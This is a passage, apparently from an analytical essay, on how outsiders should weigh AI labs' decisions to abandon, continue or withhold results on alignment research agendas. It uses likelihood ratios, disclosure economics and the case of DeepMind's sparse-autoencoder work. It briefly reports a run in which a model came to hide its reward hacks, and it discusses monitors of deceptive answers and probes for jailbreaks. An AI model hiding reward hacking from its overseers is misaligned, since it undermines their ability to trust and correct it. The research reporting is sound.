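The ratio drops quickly at first because a 5% chance of an unrelated cut raises the share of good agendas that end by almost half, from 10% to 14.5%, but hardly changes the share of bad ones that end.

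Chaos in a lab limits how strongly its decision to abandon an agenda counts as evidence, even if the lab judges agendas perfectly. At n = 0.3, a lab that spotted every bad agenda and never misjudged a good one would still abandon 30% of its good agendas, so the ratio could not exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. At n = 0.6, the maximum is about 1.7.

Outsiders seldom know n. If they think it is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.6, the correct ratio is 1.7. This is lower than 2.4, the average of the two ratios in the table, because a lab with a high n drops more agendas, so any given exit is more likely to have come from a lab like that.

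How confident someone should be after an exit also depends on how confident they were before it. At n = 0.3, someone who was 80% confident in an agenda should still be 69% confident after the exit, while someone who started at 20% should drop to about 12%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from an exit is and still disagree about whether to work on the agenda.

### Merit-based cuts and committed labs

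The model assumes that reorganisations hit good and bad agendas equally. The genetic evidence on stopped drug trials suggests otherwise, since trials that ended for business reasons tended to have weaker science behind them. If non-evidential reasons end 40% of bad agendas and 20% of good ones, the average is still 30%, but the lab now drops 70% of bad agendas and 28% of good ones. The ratio of these rates rises from 1.8 to 2.5, and the chance that a dropped agenda is good falls from 36% to 29%.

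A lab that has publicly committed itself to an agenda should need stronger evidence to give it up. Suppose private evidence makes such a lab drop only 30% of bad agendas and 2% of good ones. With n at 0.05, it drops 33.5% of bad agendas and 6.9% of good ones. The ratio is 4.9, compared with 3.6 for an ordinary lab.

This advantage disappears if the committed lab reorganises often. At n = 0.3 its ratio is only 1.6, slightly below the ordinary lab's 1.8, because it rarely stops in response to evidence and so most of its exits have other causes. Commitment makes an exit stronger evidence only if it also protects the agenda from unrelated cuts. OpenAI's promises to the Superalignment team evidently gave little protection, since the company closed the team about ten months into a four-year plan.

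### What a stated reason adds

Labs often give a reason for abandoning an agenda, but it may not be the real one. Suppose again that n = 0.3, and that a lab that stops because of private evidence admits this 60% of the time and calls the decision "strategic" the other 40%. A lab that stops without such evidence truthfully calls the decision strategic.

| Stated reason | Of 100 bad agendas | Of 100 good agendas | Ratio against the agenda |
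| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It did not work" | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| "Strategic" | 35 | 31 | 1.13 |

A lab's admission that an agenda failed is as strong as the private evidence behind it, whatever the value of n. Calling the decision "strategic" gives almost no information. Of the 66 agendas that end with that explanation, 24 had bad results that the lab didn't disclose, and the lab dropped the other 42 because of its own circumstances.

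If labs never disguised their reasons, a strategic exit would be evidence for the agenda, because it would imply that the lab had found nothing damning. The lab would have dropped 15 bad agendas and 27 good ones for strategic reasons, a ratio of 1.8 in the agenda's favour. With these numbers, a strategic explanation is no evidence either way when labs disguise 30% of their evidence-driven exits as strategic. People who treat "strategic" as a euphemism for failure are therefore assuming that labs disguise well over 30% of them.

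The calculation also assumes that labs are as likely to disguise their reason for abandoning a good agenda as a bad one. A lab might admit more readily that a method failed when the failure is obvious to everyone. An admission of failure would then be even stronger evidence against the agenda, and a strategic explanation would be slightly weaker evidence.

### Why carrying on is informative

When a lab keeps an agenda, outsiders gain evidence that the agenda is good. The lab keeps it only if neither private evidence nor a non-evidential reason leads the lab to drop it. If n is the chance of a non-evidential reason doing so, the chance of keeping the agenda is 0.9 × (1 − n) if it is good and 0.5 × (1 − n) if it is bad. The (1 − n) cancels when we divide, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, in the agenda's favour whatever n is. This raises a 50% prior that the agenda is good to 64%.

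A lab could abandon an agenda because of a reorganisation or because of damning results, so frequent reorganisations make exits harder to interpret. When an agenda survives, outsiders know that neither cause ended it. The lack of a reorganisation is equally likely for good and bad agendas, so only the lack of damning results helps distinguish them. Agosta (2013), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" Node Distributions, a Property of "Noisy-Or" Models*, shows that the causes in a noisy OR stay independent in exactly one state of the evidence, which here is the lab continuing the agenda.

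At a turbulent lab, a decision to continue an agenda can therefore be more informative than a decision to abandon it. At n = 0.6, stopping gives a ratio of only 1.25 against the agenda, while continuing gives 1.8 in its favour. Outsiders following such a lab should pay more attention to the few agendas it keeps than to the many it drops.

The figure of 1.8 depends on the assumptions. If cuts are more likely to end bad agendas than good ones, as in the 40% and 20% example, surviving them is also evidence that an agenda is good, and the ratio rises to 2.4. For the committed lab, the ratio falls to 1.4, because that lab would have continued most bad agendas anyway.

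### Why the share of reasons is not enough

The share of exits that labs make because of evidence does not directly give the weight of an exit. At n = 0.3, a lab drops 102 of the 200 agendas, and private evidence was enough to end 60 of those, or 59%. Yet the ratio is only 1.8, so an exit is weaker evidence against the agenda than that share might suggest.

The share leaves out how well the evidence separates good agendas from bad ones. Three labs could have the same n and the same share, and their exits could still differ a lot in weight:

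| Agendas that private evidence would end | Share of exits involving evidence | Ratio against the agenda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 of 100 bad, 30 of 100 good | 59% | 1 |
| 50 of 100 bad, 10 of 100 good | 59% | 1.8 |
| 60 of 100 bad, none of 100 good | 59% | 2.4 |

The lab in the top row is sincere and looks at its results, but its tests can't distinguish a good agenda from a bad one. A poor benchmark could cause this, as could a habit of giving up whenever a method fails to help with the next model. A survey of managers would produce the same 59% at this lab as at the lab in the bottom row. So even if labs matched the roughly 70% that researchers have found for drug projects, the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to about 3.7.

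### When another explanation turns up

Outsiders sometimes learn more about an exit afterwards, for example that the company was reorganising at the time. *Unifying Computing and Cognition* recounts an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A colleague phones to say that your burglar alarm has gone off, and you rush home. If you then hear about an earthquake on the radio, you should worry less about burglars, because the earthquake could have set off the alarm. Pearl calls this "explaining away".

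Suppose an outsider knows only that a lab has dropped an agenda. With n at 0.3, there is a 59% chance that the lab had evidence strong enough to make it stop. The outsider then learns that a reorganisation ended half of the lab's agendas regardless of merit, so n for this agenda was 0.5. The chance that the lab had such evidence falls to 46%, the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.4, and the chance that the agenda is good rises from 36% to 42%.

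If the outsider knows that the reorganisation would certainly have ended this agenda, the ratio falls to 1 and the chance that the agenda is good returns to 50%. The reorganisation fully explains the exit but doesn't show that the results were good, so the chance that the lab had damning evidence is still 30%, as it was before anyone heard about the exit.

A reorganisation explains away less of the evidence if it took merit into account. If cuts end 40% of bad agendas and 20% of good ones, bad agendas are twice as likely to be cut, so learning that a cut ended an agenda still gives a likelihood ratio of 2 against it. In the Superalignment case, an outsider should treat the closure as almost no evidence against the agenda if they think the leaders' resignations were enough to end the team and were equally likely whether or not the agenda was sound. An outsider who thinks the leaders would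 have stayed if the work had been going well should give the closure more weight.

Another explanation can make the private evidence more likely. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) points out that explaining away requires that each cause can produce the effect alone. A fire needs both flammable material and a spark, so someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material should become more confident that there was a spark.

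Some labs may abandon an agenda when its results are disappointing and the budget is tight, but not for either reason alone. Suppose half of bad agendas and a tenth of good ones have disappointing results, budgets are tight 30% of the time, and an unrelated accident ends 5% of agendas. An exit is then 2.5 times as likely for a bad agenda as for a good one. If an outsider learns that the budget was tight, the ratio rises to 3.6, because the exit was probably caused by disappointing results and the tight budget together rather than by an accident. Before dismissing an exit as a budget cut, an outsider should therefore ask whether the lab would have cut an agenda that was doing well.

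### When the results are public

A lab's exit from a research agenda is weaker evidence against the agenda if the lab was also reorganising, because the reorganisation may have caused the exit. Published results also make the exit less informative, because outsiders can examine the lab's evidence directly instead of inferring it from the decision. If a lab publishes everything it knows, its results screen off the decision, meaning that the decision gives outsiders no further evidence.

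Suppose the lab's private evidence is the result of one test, which 50 of 100 bad agendas and 10 of 100 good ones fail. If the lab publishes a failure, readers should lower their estimate that the agenda is good from 50% to 10 in 60, or 17%. If the lab then drops the agenda, the estimate should stay at 17%, because the lab drops every agenda that fails the test, good or bad. Multiplying the likelihood ratio of 5 for the test by 1.8 for the exit would count the same failure twice and give 10%.

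The same holds if the agenda passes the published test and the lab drops it anyway. In this model, the lab must have had a reason unrelated to the evidence, and such a reason is equally likely for good and bad agendas.

In practice, labs publish only part of what they know. Suppose that, among agendas with the same published results, unpublished experience would make the lab stop 20% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. At n = 0.3, the exit then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. This is still some evidence against the agenda, but less than the 1.8 it would have had if the lab had published nothing.

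Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explaining their decision to move away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), called their experiments "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own" and also pointed to negative results that other groups had already published. Anyone who had read those papers already had some of the evidence behind the decision. To avoid counting that evidence twice, such a reader would have to consider only what the decision reveals about what else the team knew.

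### When several labs stop

If two labs drop the same agenda, their ratios can be multiplied only if the exits are independent given the truth. This means that once someone knows whether the agenda is good or bad, learning that one lab has stopped doesn't change the chance that the other has. At n = 0.3, where each ratio is about 1.8, the product is about 3.1 (calculated before rounding), and at n = 0.05 it is 13.

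Labs can fail this condition in several ways. The table below compares them with n at 0.3 for both labs.

| Relationship between the labs | Ratio for two exits | Chance the agenda is good, from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent given the truth | 3.1 | 24% |
| Same evidence, separate reorganisations | 3.0 | 25% |
| One copies the other's exit half the time | 2.1 | 32% |
| Same outside pressure, separate evidence | 1.5 | 39% |

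Whether the labs share all their evidence makes surprisingly little difference here. A single exit might have been due to a reorganisation, but two labs are unlikely to have reorganised independently at the same time, so the second exit suggests that the evidence was the cause. Sharing evidence matters far more at stable labs. With n at 0.05, the ratio for two exits is 4.9 if the labs share their evidence, compared with 13 if they don't. Further exits could not raise the ratio for shared evidence above 5, because every lab would be reacting to the same result.

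Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that some shared pressure, such as a rush to release products, makes both labs drop the agenda, and that otherwise each decides on its own evidence. Two exits then have a lower ratio than the 1.8 for a single exit, because the coincidence suggests that the labs were under pressure. If one lab leaves and the other stays, there was no such pressure, so the lab that left did so on its own evidence. The ratio is then 2.8, even after allowing for the other lab's decision to stay. If the labs were independent, an exit and a decision to stay would almost exactly cancel out.

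This applies to a real pair of labs, DeepMind and Anthropic. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved over the past year from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift that had begun around the time of DeepMind's announcement, which the team had probably read.

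The two labs also face some of the same pressures. One of Anthropic's reasons was that models now write down less of their thinking. Lindsey cites a similar finding from OpenAI, that written reasoning is less useful for monitoring GPT-6 Astra than it was for GPT-5.6 Sol. If this is happening at several labs, interpretability teams everywhere have a reason to work on problems they can help with soon, whether or not complete reverse-engineering is possible. Treating the two shifts as independent evidence against reverse-engineering would therefore give them too much weight.

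### When one exit causes another

Copying can be rational. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms racing to make the same invention. Each starts with a private signal about how promising the project is, and the signals are independent given the truth. Both firms grow more pessimistic as time passes without an invention, but each sees that its rival is still in the race and takes this as evidence that the rival's signal was good.

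When one firm quits, the other can infer from the timing how favorable the quitter's signal was. It may learn that it has been too optimistic, quit at once and regret not having left earlier, which Moscarini and Squintani call the survivor's curse. The likelihood ratios for the two firms' signals can be multiplied, but those for their exits can't, because the first exit caused the second. The second exit is still some evidence against the agenda, since a firm with a very favorable signal of its own would have stayed.

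Moscarini and Squintani mention the "fifth generation" computers of the 1980s as research that several teams started and then dropped. Projects in Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community tried to build machines to do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. All had given up by the early 1990s, after the few machines they produced failed commercially. Four independent exits at n = 0.3 would give a ratio of about 9.5 against the idea. But large-scale parallel computing later succeeded in other forms, and today's AI chips depend on it.

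Drug companies' behaviour gives a rough idea of how common copying is. Krieger found that exit rates doubled after a rival dropped a closely related project, but that the increase lasted only about six months for the average project. If the rival's news caused the whole increase, it prompted about half of the exits in that period. If AI labs behave similarly, an exit a few weeks after a rival's deserves much less independent weight than one two years later.

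Labs can also copy each other's decisions to start or continue work. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study of more than 9,000 projects at the 15 largest drug companies. Early information from a rival's projects made a company more likely to take a drug into trials, but these decisions were not linked to a higher chance of approval. If four labs keep working on an agenda partly because the others do, outsiders shouldn't multiply by 1.8 once for each lab.

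### What the model leaves out

The model has only good agendas and bad ones. "Good" could mean, for example, that the idea is true or that the work will finish in time. The figures of 50% and 10% would be different for each meaning, so anyone using the model should choose one first. If the question is whether the idea could ever work, the two figures would probably be closer together and their ratio lower.

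The calculation also doesn't account for time. A lab that faces a 5% chance of an unrelated cut each year has a 40% chance of at least one in ten years, so n has to match the period in question. Each year that a lab continues the agenda counts as separate evidence for it only if the lab learns something new that year and would act on it.

The private evidence in the model is all or nothing, whereas real results are often mildly disappointing for years. The model also assumes that outsiders know whether the lab has stopped, but they often don't when a lab goes quiet.

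## How commercial incentives and selective publication distort the signal

An AI lab's silence about an agenda does not necessarily mean that the agenda failed, though many outsiders assume it does. AI labs practise selective publication, which means they release or hold back results according to what the results show, and a company that sells AI models has reasons to hold back successes as well as failures.

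### Four kinds of result

What a lab gains or loses by publishing depends on whether the work succeeded and whether it could improve something the lab or a rival sells.

| | High product value | Low product value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The work succeeded | The lab tends to advertise the benefit but delay or withhold the method, because rivals could copy it. | The lab tends to publish in full, which helps its reputation and its hiring. |
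| The work failed | The lab tends to keep quiet. The result may expose a weakness in a product, and publishing it would save rivals from repeating the mistake. | The lab has little to hide, but researchers have little reason to spend weeks writing it up. |

A lab may publish nothing about a research agenda because the work failed, because it succeeded and the lab wants to keep the results to itself, or because nobody bothered to write a paper.

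Alignment research varies in product value. Work on how networks represent concepts mostly has little, while a cheap way to stop a chatbot flattering its users has a lot. An agenda's product value can also change, as RLHF's did when OpenAI used it in ChatGPT. Labs have one extra reason to share successful safety methods, since an accident at a rival could bring regulation on all of them, but they also have commercial reasons not to share.

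### Why hiding bad news should fail, and why it doesn't

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sceptical readers can force full disclosure. For example, five labs' methods might score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the same test. Readers know that every lab ran the test, but they see a score only if the lab publishes it.

- If readers assume that a silent lab has the average score of 3, the labs with 4 and 5 gain by publishing.
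- The silent labs then have scores of 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the lab with 3 publishes.
- The remaining two average 1.5, so the lab with 2 publishes.
- Only the lab with 1 stays silent, and readers can work out its score.

The argument requires that publishing costs nothing, that labs can't fake a score, and that readers know every lab has one. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that it fails without the last condition. Suppose each lab had only a 60% chance of running the test. Many silent labs would then have no score to report, and a reader's best guess for those would still be 3. Readers can't tell them from labs that scored a 1 or a 2 and kept quiet. They should therefore expect about 2.4 from a silent lab, so a lab with a 2 does better by not publishing.

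Dye's objection applies fully to AI labs. They don't register their experiments, and they often drop an idea before testing it properly, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a lab got a bad result or no result. The first condition also fails when a success has product value, because publishing it helps competitors.

### What silence is worth

If a lab pursues 100 agendas, half of them good, gets a decisive result on each with probability 0.6, and publishes only favorable results, then on average it will publish 30 successes. It will publish nothing about the other 20 good agendas or any of the 50 bad ones. An agenda the lab is silent about therefore has a 20 in 70 (29%) chance of being good.

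If the lab has a decisive result with probability only 0.2, it publishes 10 successes. That leaves 40 good agendas and 50 bad ones, so the chance that an unpublished agenda is good is 44%. Silence is weaker evidence against an agenda when the lab was unlikely to have a decisive result. If the probability is 0.6 again but the lab withholds half of its good results for commercial reasons, it publishes 15 successes. That leaves 35 good agendas and 50 bad ones, so the chance is 41%.

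The general formula is:

likelihood ratio against the agenda = (1 − d × f) / (1 − d × s)

Here d is the chance that the lab has a decisive result, s is the share of successes it publishes, and f is the share of failures it publishes.

| d | Successes published | Failures published | Ratio against the agenda | Chance it is good, from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | All | None | 2.5 | 29% |
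| 0.2 | All | None | 1.25 | 44% |
| 0.6 | Half | None | 1.4 | 41% |
| 0.6 | Half | Half | 1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | None | Half | 0.7 | 59% |

Silence counts against an agenda only if s is larger than f. In the last row s is smaller, so silence is mild evidence that the agenda works.

The two columns of the four-case table should therefore be read differently. As a guess, suppose that a lab publishes 90% of successes and 30% of failures when the work has low product value, but only 30% and 10% when the value is high. With d at 0.6, silence gives a ratio of 1.8 against the first kind of agenda and about 1.15 against the second. A lab's silence is thus stronger evidence against basic interpretability research than against a training method that would improve its chatbot.

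### Whether readers are sceptical enough

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the Grossman and Milgrom argument in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing, but couldn't lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high guesses, whatever the number was.

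Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. When a number was withheld, many receivers weren't sceptical enough and guessed too high, unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more.

Receivers in the game knew that the sender always had a number, so they had no reason to think that a silent sender had nothing to report. People who follow AI labs don't know whether a silent lab has a result, so they can more reasonably assume that its silence is innocent. They also rarely find out what a lab held back, so they get very little of the feedback that helped receivers in the experiment. They therefore probably read too little into silence, at least about research that a lab would have been happy to publish if it had worked.

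But no sender in the game had a reason to hide a 5, while a lab may have commercial reasons to hide a good result. A reader who learned from the game to treat all silence as bad news would judge agendas with high product value too harshly.

### What labs are reported to hold back

The clearest evidence of selective publication at a frontier lab concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made its internal review of papers stricter and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing its work on the transformer, the design modern language models are based on.

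Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites two other claims from the same report. Researchers said that the company had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work that showed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The first claim fits the four-case table's prediction for failures with high product value. The second is more surprising, since one might expect a company to want to publish a rival's faults. If labs are reluctant to do so, outsiders can't count on competition to expose failures.

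According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was changing its rules so that its teams could keep contributing to wider research. The newspaper relied on unnamed staff, but Demis Hassabis, who was then running the lab, later confirmed the general direction. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, quotes him as saying that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he thought was a shame but understandable.

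People at top labs usually tell Albergotti that secrecy hardly slows progress, because researchers change employers so often that the work might as well be public. If they're right, rival labs hear about many unpublished results anyway, and selective publication mostly misleads academics, funders and governments.

If the embargo keeps a lab from publishing a strategic success for six months, outsiders can't tell from silence during those months whether the work succeeded, and only later silence should count as evidence. But not every paper is strategic, and it isn't clear how much alignment research the embargo covers.

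The best-known dispute at OpenAI is about economics. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cites four unnamed sources who said that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. One was that of Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports a farewell message in which he described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". He now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

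OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and expanded the team's scope to cover how people use AI, its benefits and its effects on society. WIRED reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the company should be a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. The two accounts can both be true, because a company can widen a team's scope and still be reluctant to publish its least welcome findings.

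Arguments over publication at OpenAI go back further. When Miles Brundage, who led its AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person there to have had trouble over research they wanted to publish. None of this is direct evidence about failed alignment methods. OpenAI might suppress a forecast of mass unemployment but still release a paper showing that debate doesn't work, because the forecast is much worse publicity.

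### Stock-market listings

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. A listing should make a lab more open about risks, which the law requires it to disclose to investors, but also more reluctant to publish bad news that could lower its share price.

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors among the 335 in Anthropic's filing. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had 38 in a filing of more than 250. Anthropic's filing includes the possibility that models develop too fast for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Despite the length of the risk section, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company. The filing is also little help in judging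 research agendas, because outsiders can't use a warning that safeguards might fail to work out which methods have already failed.

Shareholders, including the staff, push in the other direction. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price will react if the company makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, and that investors will then have reason to press it. He was talking about decisions such as delaying a model, but the same reasoning probably extends to papers, since a finding that one of the company's main safety methods doesn't work could also move the price, and the researchers who would report it own some of the shares.

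Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the day of the listing the company would not bend to business or political pressure. It is too early to check whether it will keep to that. Two weeks after the listing, the interpretability team published its frank post about changing priorities, which is mildly reassuring, but the post didn't report a failure in any product.

### Failures that labs published anyway

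Labs do publish some unflattering results. When Google reported the run in which a model came to hide more of its reward hacks, it admitted that it had penalised the model's reasoning by mistake. Google DeepMind's SAE team published negative results about its own method in March 2025, shortly before the Financial Times report appeared.

Both cases fit the right-hand column of the four-case table better than the left. Google's run was separate from its production models, and DeepMind did not sell SAEs. The cases show that f, the share of failures that a lab publishes, is above zero for work with low product value. They don't show how far above, because outsiders can't count the unpublished failures.

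Anthropic's interpretability team has reduced another obstacle, the effort of writing a full paper. It regularly posts short notes on work in progress, including minor points that will probably never become papers, and asks readers to treat them like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. In principle, these notes are a good place to report failures that nobody would otherwise write up, but they contain successes too.

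For example, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report a modest success in *Circuits Updates*. They studied features, the units into which methods such as SAEs break a model's activity. Researchers usually describe a feature by the text that activates it most strongly and the words it makes more likely, but two features that look the same by these standards can behave differently. When the team asked a model for the colour of grass, two features for "green" were active, but only one of them changed the answer to red when suppressed. The other was connected to later features for writing colours as computer codes.

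Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the correct one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing would average 0.5.

| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
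| That text and the words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| That text and its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The note fairly presents this as a small step forward, but the same numbers also show that the usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. The team had picked features that look alike, so this overstates the problem for features in general, and ten groups is a small sample. Still, outsiders looking for a lab's negative results will often find them reported as the baseline in a paper about an improvement.

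### Bias without fraud or secrecy

Commercial incentives can mislead outsiders even if every researcher is honest and every lab publishes all its results. Philosophers of science have built two models of how this happens.

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner model how a company can bias research without changing any scientist's mind. Scientists sincerely disagree about how to test a product, and the company funds those whose methods happen to favour its product. The money lets them run more experiments, which makes them more prominent, and newcomers copy the methods of prominent scientists. Holman and Bruner's historical example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Companies supported researchers who measured success by whether the heartbeat became regular, and doctors widely prescribed the drugs to people who had had heart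 attacks. A large trial later found that some of the drugs made these patients more likely to die.

A lab's funding choices can make published results more favourable to an alignment method even if nobody alters or hides anything and the method doesn't improve. Suppose half of all researchers use a test that the method passes 70% of the time, and half use a stricter test that it passes 40% of the time. If everyone runs ten experiments, 55% of published results are favourable. If a lab then pays for the group using the easier test to run 30 experiments each, the figure rises to 62.5%. If newcomers copy the two groups in proportion to their output, three-quarters of the next generation will use the easier test, and with the same funding, 67% of results will be favourable.

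Frontier labs have more ways to select researchers than drug companies do, because they also employ many of them and control access to the largest models. DeepMind's recent history suggests how this might work. According to Zeki, a company data firm, DeepMind hired about 12 people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. The decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's founder told Nolan that more research-minded staff were looking elsewhere. Rivals were also offering large sums, so the rules are at most part of the explanation. To the extent that the rules do drive people away, those who stay will be the ones who mind secrecy less.

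Even successful research teams are subject to this kind of selection. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, led to a Nobel prize in 2024. By August 2026, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left, and the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work over the preceding year, some of it on Gemini, its main commercial model. An outsider who knew only that the team had scattered might guess that the research had failed.

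The second model, from James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Bruner's *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), concerns the sharing of results. It draws on the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the harm from smoking. Scientists run honest experiments, some of which give misleading results by chance. A company collects the misleading results and passes them on to policymakers. Every result it shares is real, but policymakers can end up believing something false while the scientists converge on the truth.

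Selective publication misleads most when studies are small. Suppose a monitor catches only 40% of deceptive answers, and a test counts as a success if the monitor catches at least half. A test with ten deceptive answers will succeed by luck about 37% of the time, so 30 such tests should give a company about 11 successes to share. If researchers split the same 300 answers into three tests of 100, there is a better than 90% chance that none of the three will succeed.

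Unlike tobacco companies, labs have to rely on their own safety methods. A lab that wrongly convinces itself that a monitor works may suffer when its own models misbehave. This gives its researchers a reason to want the truth, though not necessarily to publish it. Even people who sincerely believe in a product can choose to publish only the results that support it.

The bias also doesn't always favour the agenda. In both models, a company wants one particular answer, but a lab's preference can change. A lab benefits from favourable results while it depends on a method, but once it drops the method, it benefits from results that make that decision look wise.

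### What to discount

A published success is weaker evidence when it may follow failed attempts that readers can't see. If a good method passes a noisy test 60% of the time and a bad one passes 10% of the time, a single pass gives a likelihood ratio of 6 in the method's favour. If the lab ran ten independent tests and reported only the best, a good method would almost certainly have passed at least once, but so would 65% of bad ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. Readers can make this correction when labs report how many attempts they made, as Chen and colleagues did for their automated researchers.

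Published failures usually need a smaller discount than published successes, because a lab has less reason to go looking for them. Once a lab has announced that it is leaving the agenda, however, it has a reason to look for failures that justify the decision. Suppose bad methods fail a test half of the time and good ones fail 10% of the time. A failure on a single test is five times as likely if the method is bad. If the lab runs ten independent tests and reports the worst result, a failure is only about 1.5 times as likely if the method is bad. Failures that a lab found before it decided to leave are therefore better evidence than failures it collected afterwards to explain the decision.

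When a lab drops an agenda and publishes nothing, the silence doesn't strengthen the case against the agenda, and it weakens the case if the lab has a record of admitting failures. In the earlier model, with a 30% chance of cuts unrelated to merit, a lab drops 65 of 100 bad agendas and 37 of 100 good ones, a ratio of 1.8. It had seen damning results in 50 of the bad cases and 10 of the good ones. If it publishes those results half of the time, 40 bad agendas and 32 good ones end without a published failure, and the ratio for such an exit falls to 1.25. If it never publishes failures, the ratio stays at 1.8. Silence needs less care when an agenda might still be running, because outsiders are then also waiting for a success that the lab would have announced.

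The more an agenda improves products, the more outsiders should discount its popularity among lab researchers, because money will attract people to it and lead to more favourable papers than its merits justify. An agenda without commercial use will have fewer researchers and thinner results, and outsiders should hold that against it less than they would if every agenda had the same funding. Product value also matters when a lab abandons an agenda. A lab gives up more when it drops work that would have helped it sell models, and outsiders may never see the results, as with the drug companies that kept quiet about commercial failures.

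Some of this uncertainty would disappear if labs announced their tests in advance. Readers would then know that a result exists, and Dye's reason for not assuming the worst about a silent lab would no longer apply. The lab in the earlier example holds back half of its successes and all of its failures. If readers know that it has finished a decisive test on each of 100 agendas, half of them good, it will stay silent about 25 good agendas and 50 bad ones. An agenda it is silent about then has a 33% chance of being good, compared with 41% when readers had to allow for tests that never took place. A lab could publish a list of finished tests without revealing how its methods work.

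## Google DeepMind's 2025 move away from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing test results on SAEs, debated them in public and explained its change of direction again eight months later. This is the best-documented move away from a research agenda in this field, so it is a good case for separating the evidence in the published results from the evidence in the decision itself.

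### SAEs and linear probes

Each layer of a language model turns every word of the text into a list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Many researchers believe that models represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list. On this theory, called superposition, each concept is a direction, meaning a pattern across many of the numbers. Because the patterns overlap, a single number would be part of several unrelated concepts.

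Researchers use SAEs to separate the overlapping patterns. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B might have 73,728 units, of which perhaps 160 are active for any one word. Each unit has its own direction, and the SAE rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active units:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here d is a unit's direction and z is its level of activity, which is usually zero. Training penalises the SAE for rebuilding the activations inaccurately and for using many units. Nobody specifies which concepts the SAE should find, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each unit seems to stand for.

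A linear probe is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and train the probe to give each number in the activations a weight. The weighted sum is the probe's score. A probe takes little compute to train, but it needs labelled examples and detects only the property they illustrate. Researchers can combine the two methods by training a probe on a handful of SAE units instead of the raw activations.

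### The harmful-intent test

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to do ambitious things, they should already do something useful that simpler methods couldn't. They tested SAEs on Gemma 2 9B by using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's refusals).

The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples that included four jailbreaks. It tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from different datasets and used two other jailbreaks. Some of these were harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as one that only asked the model to put a dangerous request in capital letters.

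The team expected ordinary probes to do well on familiar data but also to pick up accidental correlations in it. It therefore thought a probe limited to a few meaningful units should do better on new jailbreaks.

It scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 out of distribution, where it ranked roughly one pair in a thousand in the wrong order.

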